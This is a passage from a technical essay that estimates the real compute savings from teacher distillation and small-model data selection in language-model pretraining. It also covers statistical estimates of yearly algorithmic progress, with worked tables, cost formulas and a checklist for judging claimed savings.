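The teacher's forward pass takes far more compute than that. An ordinary training step takes 6N operations per token, and a teacher of the same size adds 2N, or 33% more. The efficiency multiplier is then 1.08/1.33, or 0.81, so training this way wastes about a fifth of the compute. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters adds 0.7/1.7 of that 33%, or 14%.

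The same calculation works for out-of-distribution text and for a second set of runs, in which the researchers trained the teacher, student and baseline on 300 billion tokens each and tried only ω = 0.2.

| Student's run | Teacher | Labelling cost | In-domain gain in text | Multiplier | Out-of-distribution gain in text | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion tokens | 1.7 billion, 50 billion tokens | 33% | +8% | 0.81 | +20% | 0.90 |
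| 50 billion tokens | 0.7 billion, 300 billion tokens | 14% | +7% | 0.94 | +26% | 1.11 |
| 300 billion tokens | 1.7 billion, 300 billion tokens | 33% | +2% | 0.77 | +46% | 1.10 |
| 300 billion tokens | 0.7 billion, 300 billion tokens | 14% | −9% | 0.80 | +38% | 1.22 |

This arithmetic is rough because it uses slopes calculated from rounded perplexities, treats an average of percentage gains as a gain in the average, and, in the last two rows, extrapolates beyond 300 billion tokens. In the second row, the two gains also come from different values of ω.

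Measured on in-domain text, no teacher in the table saves enough compute to make up for producing its labels, but three of the four do on out-of-distribution text. The gap between the two measures widens in the longer runs. When the run became six times as long, the gain from a same-size teacher at ω = 0.2 fell from 1.0% to 0.2% on in-domain text, but only from 3.0% to 2.8% on out-of-distribution text. Returns to ordinary training had diminished by then, so matching that 2.8% without a teacher takes much more text. A student trained on 300 billion tokens has seen 176 tokens per parameter, close to the 195 in Google's run, so it's less surprising that Google found a large saving by benchmark scores and almost none by loss.

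Switching the teacher off early would improve these figures. A same-size teacher used for only the first sixth of the run would add about 6% to the compute instead of 33%. If the method still produced the full 1% in-domain gain, that gain would slightly outweigh the added compute.

### Four ways to count the teacher

All these multipliers treat the teacher as free apart from its labels. The 0.7-billion teacher that read 300 billion tokens took about 1.26×10²¹ FLOP to train, though, which is 2.5 times as much as the student it taught for 50 billion tokens. Whether this counts depends on who needed the teacher and why. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the accounting in a study done mainly at Apple. With a forward pass counted as 2N operations per token, their cost equation becomes

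**total compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + a × 2 × N_T × D_S + b × 6 × N_T × D_T**

N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and the teacher, D_S is the text the student learns from and D_T the text the teacher was trained on. The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's labelling and the third is the teacher's own training. Set a to 1 if the project has to pay for the labels and to 0 if it doesn't, and do the same with b for the teacher's training. For the student of 1.7 billion parameters and the teacher of 0.7 billion, this gives:

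| Case | a | b | When it applies | Total FLOP | Relative to the student's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher free | 0 | 0 | The labels already exist | 5.1×10²⁰ | 1.00 |
| Labels paid | 1 | 0 | The teacher exists but still has to read the student's text | 5.8×10²⁰ | 1.14 |
| Teacher training paid | 0 | 1 | The teacher is new, and many students will reuse its stored labels | 1.77×10²¹ | 3.47 |
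| Both paid | 1 | 1 | The teacher is new and serves one student | 1.84×10²¹ | 3.61 |

With the last total, a developer could instead train the student in the ordinary way on about 180 billion tokens and reach an in-domain perplexity of about 10.7, compared with 12.1 for the distilled student.

A developer can reuse a teacher's labels without running the teacher again only by storing them, and full soft labels take up a lot of space. In Lu and Liu's models, each label consists of 128,256 probabilities. At two bytes per probability, the labels for 50 billion tokens would fill about 13 petabytes. A developer would realistically store probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position, a shortcut that Busbridge and colleagues also examined, or run the teacher again for each student.

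To find out when distillation is worth these costs, the team trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of C4, a collection of English web text. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss from its size, its training text and the teacher's loss:

**student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation gap**

The imitation gap shrinks as the student gets more parameters and more text, and grows as the teacher improves. The teacher's size and training text matter only because they affect its loss. Lu and Liu found the same for in-domain perplexity when ω was high, but on other text a smaller teacher could beat a larger one that had a lower loss.

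When the teacher's compute is left out of the count, or only the compute for producing its labels is included, distillation beats ordinary training at modest compute budgets. Ordinary training catches up once the budget is large enough, and larger students need a larger budget for this to happen. With a fixed teacher, ordinary training then does better. With the best possible teacher for the student, the two methods end up equal, because distillation changes how fast the student learns but not what a model of its size can represent.

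When the budget has to cover the teacher's training, ordinary training gives the lower loss at every budget until the two methods converge at very large ones. The researchers say this should be expected, since otherwise copying another model could beat learning directly from the data for the same compute. That argument is not conclusive, because soft labels carry more information per token than the text itself, and no theorem rules out that they could save more compute than they take to make. The fitted formula is the evidence, and it clearly favors ordinary training over training a teacher for a single student.

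Under the formula, the best teacher also depends on which compute is counted. If only the compute for producing labels counts, the best teacher with a given loss is a small one trained on an enormous amount of text. If the teacher's training counts and its labels can be reused, the usual compute-optimal balance of model size and text is best. Small teachers therefore make most sense when someone else has already trained them for a long time.

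### How far these results apply to SALT

Busbridge and colleagues trained their students on soft labels alone, so a student with unlimited parameters and text would end up with exactly the teacher's loss, however poor the teacher. SALT's student stops using the teacher early, so it doesn't have this limit. Busbridge and colleagues report that soft labels alone did about as well as the best mixture in their tests, but Lu and Liu got much worse results from soft labels alone whenever the teacher was small. The formula is therefore a poor guide to what a small teacher can do when its labels are only part of the training or are dropped early.

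It also measures distillation by loss on text like the training data, where the gains are smallest, and its predictions are off by up to about 1% of the loss. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, a 1% change in loss corresponds to about 20% in compute, so an error that large could hide a saving the size of SALT's, as measured by loss. The accounting doesn't depend on any of this and applies to SALT without changes.

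### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

Both studies found that better teachers increase the savings only up to a point. In the first table above, the out-of-distribution gain from the 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 8.9% when the teacher had trained on 100 billion tokens and fell to 7.2% at 300 billion. The exam gain peaked earlier, at 30 billion tokens, though its decline from 4.3% to 2.8% could be chance. Busbridge and colleagues found that student loss fell and then rose as the teacher improved, a pattern researchers call the capacity gap.

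They explain it with a simple mathematical model in which the thing to be learned has four independent parts, each of strength 1. No model can have a total strength, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared strengths, above 1.2. The student can represent only the first two parts.

- A teacher that also knows only two parts can give each a strength of 0.85. Its error is 1.43, and a student that copies it has the same error.
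- A teacher that knows all four parts has to spread its strength more thinly, at 0.6 each. Its own error drops to 0.80. But the student can copy only the first two parts, now at 0.6, so its error rises to 1.52.

The stronger teacher has used part of its capacity on things the student can't learn, and it does worse on the things the student can. Real language models are far more complicated, but small neural networks trained on an artificial puzzle showed the same U-shaped curve. The effect also appeared when the teacher's size stayed fixed and it got more training data, so it depends on the gap in how much the two models can learn, not just on their parameter counts.

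Because of the capacity gap, savings from distillation don't grow indefinitely as the teacher improves. The gap matters less for a small teacher of a large student, where the usual problem is that the teacher is too weak.

### The full bill for Google's teacher

Rawat and colleagues counted the teacher's labelling in their 28% saving but not its training. The teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters to the student's 2.8 billion, trained for just as many steps. Measured in steps of the large model, its training therefore cost

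**208,000 × 1.5 / 2.8 = about 111,000 step equivalents**

SALT needed 150,500 step equivalents to match the baseline's 208,000 by benchmark average. If k students share one teacher, each needs 150,500 + 111,000/k.

| Who pays for the teacher | Step equivalents per student | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 262,000 | 0.79 |
| Two students | 206,000 | 1.01 |
| Three students | 188,000 | 1.11 |
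| Ten students | 162,000 | 1.29 |
| Nobody (it already exists) | 150,500 | 1.38 |

When the teacher's compute is included, training one student takes 26% more compute than ordinary training. If two students share the teacher, the total is roughly the same as training both the ordinary way. Measured by loss, the net saving is only 3 to 4%, or about 6,000 to 8,000 step equivalents per student, so 14 to 18 students would have to share the teacher to offset its compute.

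The researchers' more strongly trained teacher, which ran for 498,000 steps, would be even harder to justify, because training it used about 267,000 step equivalents of compute, more than the entire baseline run.

In their introduction, Rawat and colleagues answer the objection that training the teacher takes compute by noting that developers often already have a suitable older or trial model. This is a good answer, because reusing a model that the developer would have trained anyway does save compute. They also suggest that small models take little enough compute to be worth training purely as teachers. Their own figures don't support that for a single student. It could hold for a teacher a tenth of the student's size, which would take only about 21,000 step equivalents to train for the same number of steps, but such a small teacher would probably also save fewer steps.

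Reusing an old model as a teacher has limits. If it splits text into different tokens from the student's, it can't supply soft labels directly. Trial models tend to be much smaller than the final one, and the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher did the most harm to the 8-billion-parameter student. A previous-generation model may be closer in size, but producing its labels takes more compute. So the teachers that need the least compute may often help least.

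How to count the teacher's training compute also depends on what the forecaster is measuring. If a compute series covers only final training runs, it leaves out the training of an existing teacher, and 1.38 is the figure to use for benchmark scores. If the series covers all the compute a developer uses, it already includes the training of any teacher the developer would have trained without SALT. Only a teacher trained specially for SALT adds to the total.

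### A checklist for a claimed saving

These questions apply to any method that is supposed to reduce training compute, whether or not it uses a teacher.

1. What result do the old and new methods both reach, and when did the baseline first reach it?
2. Does the saving appear in loss as well as in benchmark scores? If not, which of the two does the forecast use?
3. How large is the gain compared with the difference between two identical runs with different random seeds? If nobody measured this, widen the error range until it includes a multiplier of 1.
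4. Did the researchers tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, and did they choose the settings on tests other than the ones they report?
5. What extra work does the method do at each step, and for how much of the run? Convert labelling, scoring and filtering into FLOP and add them.
6. Which extra models does it need, and would they exist anyway? If not, add their training and divide it by the number of runs that will really share them.
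7. At how many model sizes and run lengths does the saving hold? With one of each, there is no basis for assuming the same percentage at a thousand times the compute.
8. Does the baseline already include the other improvements that a leading developer would use?
9. Has another group reproduced the saving itself, or only the direction of the effect?

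## Choosing training examples with a small model

A small model can also reduce training compute by selecting the text a larger model trains on. The small model, called a reference model, scores every candidate document, and the large model trains in the ordinary way on those with suitable scores. SALT's selection variant did this only in the first stage of training.

The large model is not trained to imitate the reference model, so a weak reference model can do harm only by discarding useful text. Each document gets a single score, which takes up far less space than soft labels, so a developer can score a collection once and reuse the scores for many training runs.

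Discarding half of a collection saves compute only if the large model then reaches the same result after training on fewer tokens. A developer could instead go through the remaining half twice, which takes just as many steps. Some headline figures measure the reduction in the collection's size rather than in compute.

### Four kinds of score

The simplest score is the reference model's perplexity on a document. The selection rule keeps documents whose perplexity falls in a chosen band, which may be low, middle or high. Very predictable and very unpredictable text can both be poor training material, and the best band depends on the collection.

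Excess loss compares two models. It is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of the reference model on the same text, as in this invented example:

| Text | Model in training | Reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery rhyme | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Random serial numbers | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Explanation of a chemical reaction | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The large model already predicts the rhyme well, and no model can predict the serial numbers. The reference model's low loss on the explanation shows that the large model could still learn it. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 paper by Mindermann and others that describes such examples as learnable, worth learning and not yet learnt. The score changes during training, so the large model has to keep processing candidates that may then be discarded. Some versions of the method select single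 tokens instead of documents, but the model still has to process the dropped tokens as context.

A quality classifier learns to tell examples of good text from ordinary web pages. DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web collection that researchers often use for comparison, uses one. The classifier's examples of good text are Reddit answers that explain things simply and a set of instructions with model answers. The classifier is fastText, a very small program that classifies text by its words and needs almost no compute.

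*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study done mainly at Apple, uses benchmark questions as the good examples. Its method, BETR, ranks 10 million documents by their similarity to the closest benchmark question and trains fastText to recognise the top tenth. The researchers also tried a language model of 302 million parameters in place of fastText. It recognised the top tenth more accurately (82.4% against 75.4%), but models trained on the documents it selected scored slightly lower.

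Gradient similarity measures whether training on a text would help with a chosen target. The gradient of a text's loss shows how that loss responds to a small change in each weight. In a model with two weights, if the target set has the gradient (1, 2) and a candidate text has (2, 1), their inner product is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. A small training step on the candidate then lowers the target loss by about 4 times the step size. A candidate with the gradient (1, −1) scores −1, so training on it would raise the target loss. Computing these scores requires a backward pass as well as a forward pass, so it takes about three times as much compute as perplexity.

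### What scoring costs

Suppose the rule keeps a fraction r of the text. For every token that the large model trains on, the reference model has to read 1/r tokens, at 2 FLOP per parameter. With N_R for the reference model's parameters and N for the large model's,

**scoring compute / training compute = (2 × N_R / r) / (6 × N) = N_R / (3 × r × N)**

A 125-million-parameter model that scores twice the tokens a 3-billion-parameter model will keep therefore adds 0.125 / (3 × 0.5 × 3), or 2.8%, to the training compute. A reference model of 1.5 billion parameters serving a model of 2.8 billion, the sizes in Google's experiment, adds 36%. Stricter rules cost more:

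| Reference model and large model | Keep half | Keep a quarter | Keep a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million and 3 billion | 2.8% | 5.6% | 14% |
| 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion | 36% | 71% | 179% |

With a 36% overhead, training on the selected text has to use 26% fewer tokens to break even, compared with 2.7% fewer at a 2.8% overhead. Neither figure includes training the reference model.

### From large reference models to small ones

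Early experiments suggested that a reference model had to be large. *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) scored 7.6 billion tokens of web text with models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters, then trained new 124-million-parameter models on the selections. Keeping the lowest-perplexity text gave the worst results. Keeping the middle half, as ranked by the 52-billion-parameter model, gave the best, lowering test perplexity by 0.97% compared with using all the text. That was 2.2% better than the best result with a 124-million-parameter reference model, which implies that selecting with the small model was slightly worse than not selecting.

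Using the 52-billion-parameter model to choose examples would never save compute overall in this setting. Its scoring pass took about 7.9×10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 32 times as much as training one of the small models. Every small model also trained for 8,000 steps, so the runs on half the text used less data but no less training compute.

The experiments also suggested ways to score documents with less compute. A reference model trained on Wikipedia beat one trained on web pages by 0.69%. A reference model stopped 55% of the way through the training text ranked documents about as well as a finished one, while one stopped at 14% gave little useful signal.

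Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, got good results from a reference model of only 125 million parameters. They trained it on 26 billion tokens and used it to discard half of each of two collections, the Pile and the mostly web-based Dolma. They then trained models of about 1 and 3 billion parameters on the rest of each collection, at 20 tokens per parameter. It worked best to keep high-perplexity text from the Pile and middle-perplexity text from Dolma.

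The measure was average accuracy on 33 question-answering tasks, adjusted for guessing. The first column of multipliers below comes from the reported number of steps needed to match the baseline. The other two columns also include the reference model's compute, estimated with the 6ND rule. This estimate assumes that the smaller model has 1.3 billion parameters, because its runs used 26 billion tokens.

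| Collection and large model | Steps only | With scoring | With the reference model's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1 billion | 1.31 | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| Pile, 3 billion | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Dolma, 1 billion | 1.29 | 1.21 | 1.09 |
| Dolma, 3 billion | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.09 |

The saving grows with model size on the Pile but shrinks on Dolma, so these runs give no basis for extrapolating to larger models. When the smaller model trained on five times as much text, its gain in average accuracy fell slightly on the Pile, from 1.89 to 1.74 points, and much more on Dolma, from 1.51 to 0.84.

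As with SALT, loss and benchmark scores diverge, here more sharply. Selection made the smaller model's test perplexity worse, 8.51 against 7.83 on the Pile and 14.33 against 13.53 on Dolma. Ankner and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair, because the test text still has the original mixture and the training text does not. That is reasonable, but the change of mixture also made the model worse at some tasks. On the Pile, selection nearly doubled the share of general web text and cut the shares of GitHub code and of two collections of scientific papers by at least two-thirds. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on symbolic problems fell from 4.9 to 2.9 even as its overall average rose by two points. Forecasters shouldn't apply the 1.45 figure to coding or mathematics.

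### Pre-training experiments since 2025

Calian and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced perplexity with scores from a 50-million-parameter model trained for the purpose. During the scorer's training, eight 400-million-parameter language models take a few training steps on text weighted by the scores, and the scorer is then adjusted to reduce those models' loss on held-out text. They used the finished scorer to filter text for models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters.

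At 1 billion parameters, the best result was a net compute saving of 46.6%, a multiplier of 1.87. That figure includes the compute for filtering but not for building the scorer, which took 58.4% as much compute as one full 1-billion-parameter training run. Counting the scorer, a developer who trained a single model would use about 12% more compute than without the filter. The multiplier would be about 1.21 for a developer who trained two models with the same scorer, and 1.69 for one who trained ten.

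BETR has the broadest evidence. The Apple team trained more than 500 models, with budgets from 6×10¹⁸ to 6×10²¹ FLOP, and fitted a curve of accuracy against compute for each filter, which is more reliable than SALT's comparison of two scores. To reach the same accuracy on ten standard benchmarks, DCLM-Baseline needed 1.8 times as much compute as BETR on one pool of web text and 2.5 times as much on another. In the second pool, BETR's compute multiplier over unfiltered text ranged from 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, to 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

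*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) claims the largest saving, an eightfold reduction in computation for GPT-2 XL, an older design with about 1.5 billion parameters. At every step, the model being trained, rather than a small reference model, scores a batch of candidates by a form of gradient similarity. Compressing the gradients keeps the reported overhead to 4.7%. But the comparison is with randomly chosen text, and the average accuracy gain was 2.2 points. As with SALT, a gap that small can correspond to a very large factor in compute late in a run. The target set also consists of documents chosen for their resemblance to benchmarks, so the eightfold figure may be a poor guide to savings on other tasks.

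*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the computation needed for selection can reduce the saving. The researchers continued training a finished model with 1.1 billion parameters. One billion selected tokens gave a better result than 10 billion tokens with the baseline method, a tenfold saving in text. The saving in GPU-hours was only 3.9-fold, because selection took roughly 42 of the shorter run's 69 GPU-hours.

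### One budget for selection and training

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, made this accounting into a general test. A method has to fit both of its costs into one compute budget K:

**training on the kept examples + scoring all the candidates ≤ K**

A selection method is fairly compared with the best result achievable by any other use of the compute budget K, including more training on randomly selected examples. The study made this comparison for fine-tuning, not pre-training. In over 600 runs, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 2.5% to 100% of a set of roughly 100 million tokens, then tested on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Two of the selection methods used perplexity and gradient scores computed by a 7-billion-parameter model. The alternatives that needed less compute were BM25, which matches words, and a small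 model that compares meanings.

Gradient selection gave the best results for a fixed number of training examples, but it was rarely worth using for a fixed amount of compute. Scoring the whole set took 1.5×10¹⁸ FLOP with perplexity and 8.3×10¹⁸ with gradients. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on all 100 million tokens takes about 4.2×10¹⁸ FLOP, so a developer could have trained on everything nearly twice with the compute used for gradient scoring. The two methods that needed little compute performed best at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the more compute-intensive ones became competitive only at 70 billion.

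From fitted curves, Yin and Rush estimate that perplexity selection is worthwhile when the trained model is about 5 times as large as the selecting one, and gradient selection when it is about 10 times as large. Their runs with 70-billion-parameter models support these ratios, but they trained no models between 13 and 70 billion parameters, so they did not test where the perplexity threshold lies. Reusing gradient scores across tasks also helps. With 7-billion-parameter models, gradient selection matched the best alternatives when the same scores were used for 10 tasks and beat them at 20.

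The budget test applies to both fine-tuning and pre-training, but these ratios don't transfer directly to pre-training. A fine-tuning project may keep 5% of its candidates, which means scoring 20 tokens for each one it trains on, while Ankner and colleagues scored two for pre-training. Developers can also reuse pre-training scores for a series of models.

Later fine-tuning studies mostly confirm that a small model can replace a large one for selecting examples. In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model reached 30.2% accuracy when trained on examples chosen by a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 31.3% when trained on examples it chose itself, but scoring the examples with the larger model took about 13 times as much compute. *SPICE* (2026) reports that selectors of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters worked for models of over 70 billion in the same family, but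 that a selector from another family did worse. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that some small models work well for gradient-based selection and others don't, with no clear relation to how much text they had trained on. A developer may therefore have to try several selectors, which takes more compute.

### Good text runs out

A strict filter works best when there is plenty of text. The top tenth of Nemotron-CC, the second pool in the Apple study, holds 630 billion tokens, while leading developers train on 15 trillion or more. A 15-trillion-token run would go through the selected text about 24 times. In experiments by Ankner and colleagues, the benefit of extra passes faded after about four. Limiting the run to four passes would require 3.75 trillion different tokens, about 60% of the pool, so the filter could discard at most about 40%.

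The best filter also becomes less strict with scale for another reason. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, where no run repeated any text, keeping the top 3% was best at 10²⁰ FLOP and keeping the top 30% was best at 10²³. Larger models seem to get more out of varied text. The fitted rule, with C for training compute in FLOP, is

**best percentage to keep = 4×10⁻⁵ × C^0.25**

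It reaches 100% at about 4×10²⁵ FLOP, close to the compute needed to train a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. If the rule held at that scale, this filter would give no gain. The researchers warn that a different curve might fit better at such scales, and the shift was much slower when they fixed the model's size and only lengthened its training. Even so, the gain clearly depends on scale, and a multiplier measured in a run of 10²¹ FLOP is probably too high for a frontier model.

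Calian and colleagues found that the best share of training data to discard was the same for models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters. This is compatible with the Apple study, in which the best filter stayed the same up to about 10²¹ FLOP, because training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP.

### Benchmarks that resemble the filter

A filter built from benchmark questions should raise scores on those benchmarks, and the Apple team measured how far the improvement extends beyond them. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same pool, changing only the filter.

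| Filter | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

BETR gained 1.7 points on the ten benchmarks when it was aimed at them, but lost 2.1 on the others. When it was aimed at the 39, it did about as well on both sets as the older filter, DCLM-Baseline. The multipliers of 1.8 and 2.5 therefore describe progress on those ten tests, and there is little sign of a general gain over DCLM-Baseline in this pool. DCLM-Baseline isn't neutral either, because its designers chose its examples of good text by testing candidates against benchmarks.

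### Weak baselines

The saving also depends on how bad the original text was. Google DeepMind's scorer worked best when it discarded 75% of the Pile but only 10% of C4, which had already been thoroughly cleaned. The improvements on C4 were small, and on some measures the filtered run never matched the ordinary one.

BETR's multiplier is 4.7 over unfiltered text and 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline in the same pool, which implies that DCLM-Baseline's own multiplier over unfiltered text is about 2.6 (4.7/1.8). A forecaster who multiplies 2.6 for the older filter by 4.7 for BETR gets about 12, but this counts the older filter's gain twice, and the correct total is 4.7. The same double counting can happen when a forecaster combines BETR's gain with a yearly rate of software progress, which already includes past improvements in data. For a developer who already filters well, 1.8 is the right starting point,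 but it applies only to the tests that BETR targets.

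## Estimating the yearly rate of gain from released models

Multiplying the savings from separate papers gives too high a total, because the savings overlap and many of the baselines are weak. Researchers usually estimate the yearly rate of software progress by comparing released models. Each model was trained with whatever mix of methods its developer chose, so the comparison already accounts for any overlap.

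Estimating the yearly gain requires a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of training compute for every model. Only the date is easy to find. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so few of them cover both old and new models, and many developers don't disclose their training compute.

### Drawing a line through the models that used the least compute

Choose a level of capability and list the models that reach it in order of release. Keep the first one, and after that only those that needed less training compute than every model before them. Then plot the logarithm of compute against the date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the yearly rate. Here is an invented example:

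| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | On the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 4×10²⁴ | Yes, the first to reach the level |
| B | July 2024 | 1.2×10²⁴ | Yes |
| C | October 2024 | 2×10²⁴ | No, B had already used less |
| D | January 2025 | 4×10²³ | Yes |

The best-fitting line through three evenly spaced points has the same slope as a line from the first point to the last. Compute falls from 4×10²⁴ to 4×10²³ FLOP in a year, so the rate is 10× a year.

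The estimated rate depends heavily on model A. If its developer had wasted compute and used 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, the same later models would give a rate of 30× a year, even though methods had improved no faster.

Short gaps between releases can cause even larger errors. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, warn that carelessly compounding this fivefold saving over twelve months could give a rate of 5¹²× a year, or about 240 million×.

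The highest well-known estimate comes from this method. It appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The author took compute estimates for models released from 2023 to 2025 from Epoch AI. The capability scores came from the Intelligence Index, in which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, averaged results from ten benchmarks. He drew a separate line for each of twelve capability levels. The median line gave 16× a year, while a weighted average of the logarithms gave 57×, rounded to 60× in the title.

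The median is a safer figure than the weighted average. The author chose the weights by judgement and gave three of the twelve lines no weight. One of the other nine, for models scoring at least 45 on the index, gave a gain of about 30,000× a year. Without that line, the weighted average drops from 57× to about 25×, while the median stays at 16×. The author expected a gain of 20× in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

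Ho and his co-authors, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, drew similar lines with a different measure of capability. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by finding the numbers that best reproduced 1,324 known scores:

**predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3 they would score 23% and 88%, respectively. Because models don't all have to take the same tests, the scale can cover a longer period than any one benchmark.

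Ho and colleagues fitted lines in ten overlapping bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide. The estimated rates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The estimate was 300× for models between 1.3 and 1.6, but 10× for models between 1.4 and 1.7. These bands mostly overlap, so the difference must come largely from which few models happened to fall on each line. They considered the method unreliable and used it only to check their main result.

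### Fitting compute and date together

The alternative is to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and to attribute the rest of the improvement over time to software. Suppose a developer trains two models by the same recipe. One uses 10²³ FLOP and reaches a capability of 1.0, and the other uses 10²⁴ FLOP and reaches 1.4, so ten times the compute adds 0.4 units. A year later, a model trained by a new recipe reaches 1.7 with 10²⁴ FLOP. The old recipe would have needed 10^(0.3/0.4), or about 5.6, times as much compute to gain the extra 0.3 units, so software progress that year was about 5.6×.

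*Algorithmic progress in language models* used loss in place of capability. The researchers gathered data on over 400 models from about 200 papers, tested 25 models themselves, and ended up with 231 usable ones from 2012 to 2023. All had a perplexity score on Penn Treebank or on one of two collections of Wikipedia text. In simplified form, the fitted equation is

**loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × t)**

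As in the 6ND rule, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, while t is the time in years. The first term is the error due to limited model size and the second is the error due to limited text. Both shrink over time even if N and D stay the same, so a year of progress has the same effect as a larger model and more text. If progress doubled the effective size every 24 months and the effective text every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

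The study's central estimate was that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a yearly gain of 2.7×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time predicted those models about as well, so the data aren't enough to tell whether the gains depend on scale.

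The rate is also an average over a long period, and compounding it is risky. The researchers calculated that progress from 2014 to 2023 would amount to a gain of about 22,000×, but they did not observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data. Such a gain would be hard to observe because nobody was training very large language models in 2014.

### Why 6× a year could be 3× or 20×

For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to their capability scale:

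**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within a family, which share the same methods and data. Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly rate of gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

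We can check how much this depends on k by rebuilding the estimate from two broader trends. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and frontier training compute grew by about 4.5× a year, the figure that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses. Then

**yearly software progress = e^(0.55 / k) / 4.5**

The numerator is the growth in effective compute that would explain the rise in capability. Dividing by 4.5 removes the part due to larger training runs.

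| Models used to find k | k | Growth in effective compute | Software progress | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 98× | 22× | 20× |
| Average of three Llama families | 0.168 | 26× | 5.9× | 6× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 16× | 3.5× | 4× |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 12× | 2.7× | 2.7× |

The short formula nearly reproduces the published rates, so most of the difference between this study's estimates comes from a single constant, k. Raising k from 0.12 to 0.20 cuts the estimated rate by a factor of about six, and the main estimate of k is based on twelve models from one developer. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 gave such a low value but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range across the three families is 1× to 50× a year.

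The estimate in the last row uses more models but is probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a simple comparison of capability with compute attributes some of the software gains to compute. Adding the release date to the regression to separate the two gave an estimate of 20× a year, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. However, their effects are still hard to separate this way because compute and methods have improved together.

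### When better laboratories also have more compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses an equation that assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the data don't fully capture the quality of a laboratory's methods, and that the missing part may influence how much compute the laboratory uses, which would bias the estimate.

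In the earlier example, ten times the compute is really worth 0.4 units and methods improve by 0.3 units a year. Suppose the two original models came from different laboratories, one with ten times the compute of the other, and an analyst assumes both used equally good methods.

| Methods of the laboratory with more compute | Apparent value of ten times the compute | Estimated yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
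| Equally good | 0.4 units | 5.6× |
| Better by 0.1 units | 0.5 units | 4.0× |
| Worse by 0.1 units | 0.3 units | 10× |

If better laboratories also have more compute, the analyst credits compute with some of the gains that came from skill, and so underestimates software progress. Skill and compute seem likely to go together, because success attracts both money and talented researchers. But sometimes the laboratories with less compute have the better methods, because a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to find savings, while a laboratory with a huge cluster can make up for mediocre methods by using more compute.

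The error could be large. Anson Ho, first author of both statistical studies above, wrote in the Epoch AI essay that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study estimated. If that means a ninth of the exponential growth rate, 2.7× a year becomes about 1.1×. Whitfill's correction can't supply a better number without data on the hidden quality. Comparing models within one family largely avoids the bias in k, but it left Ho and colleagues with only twelve models.

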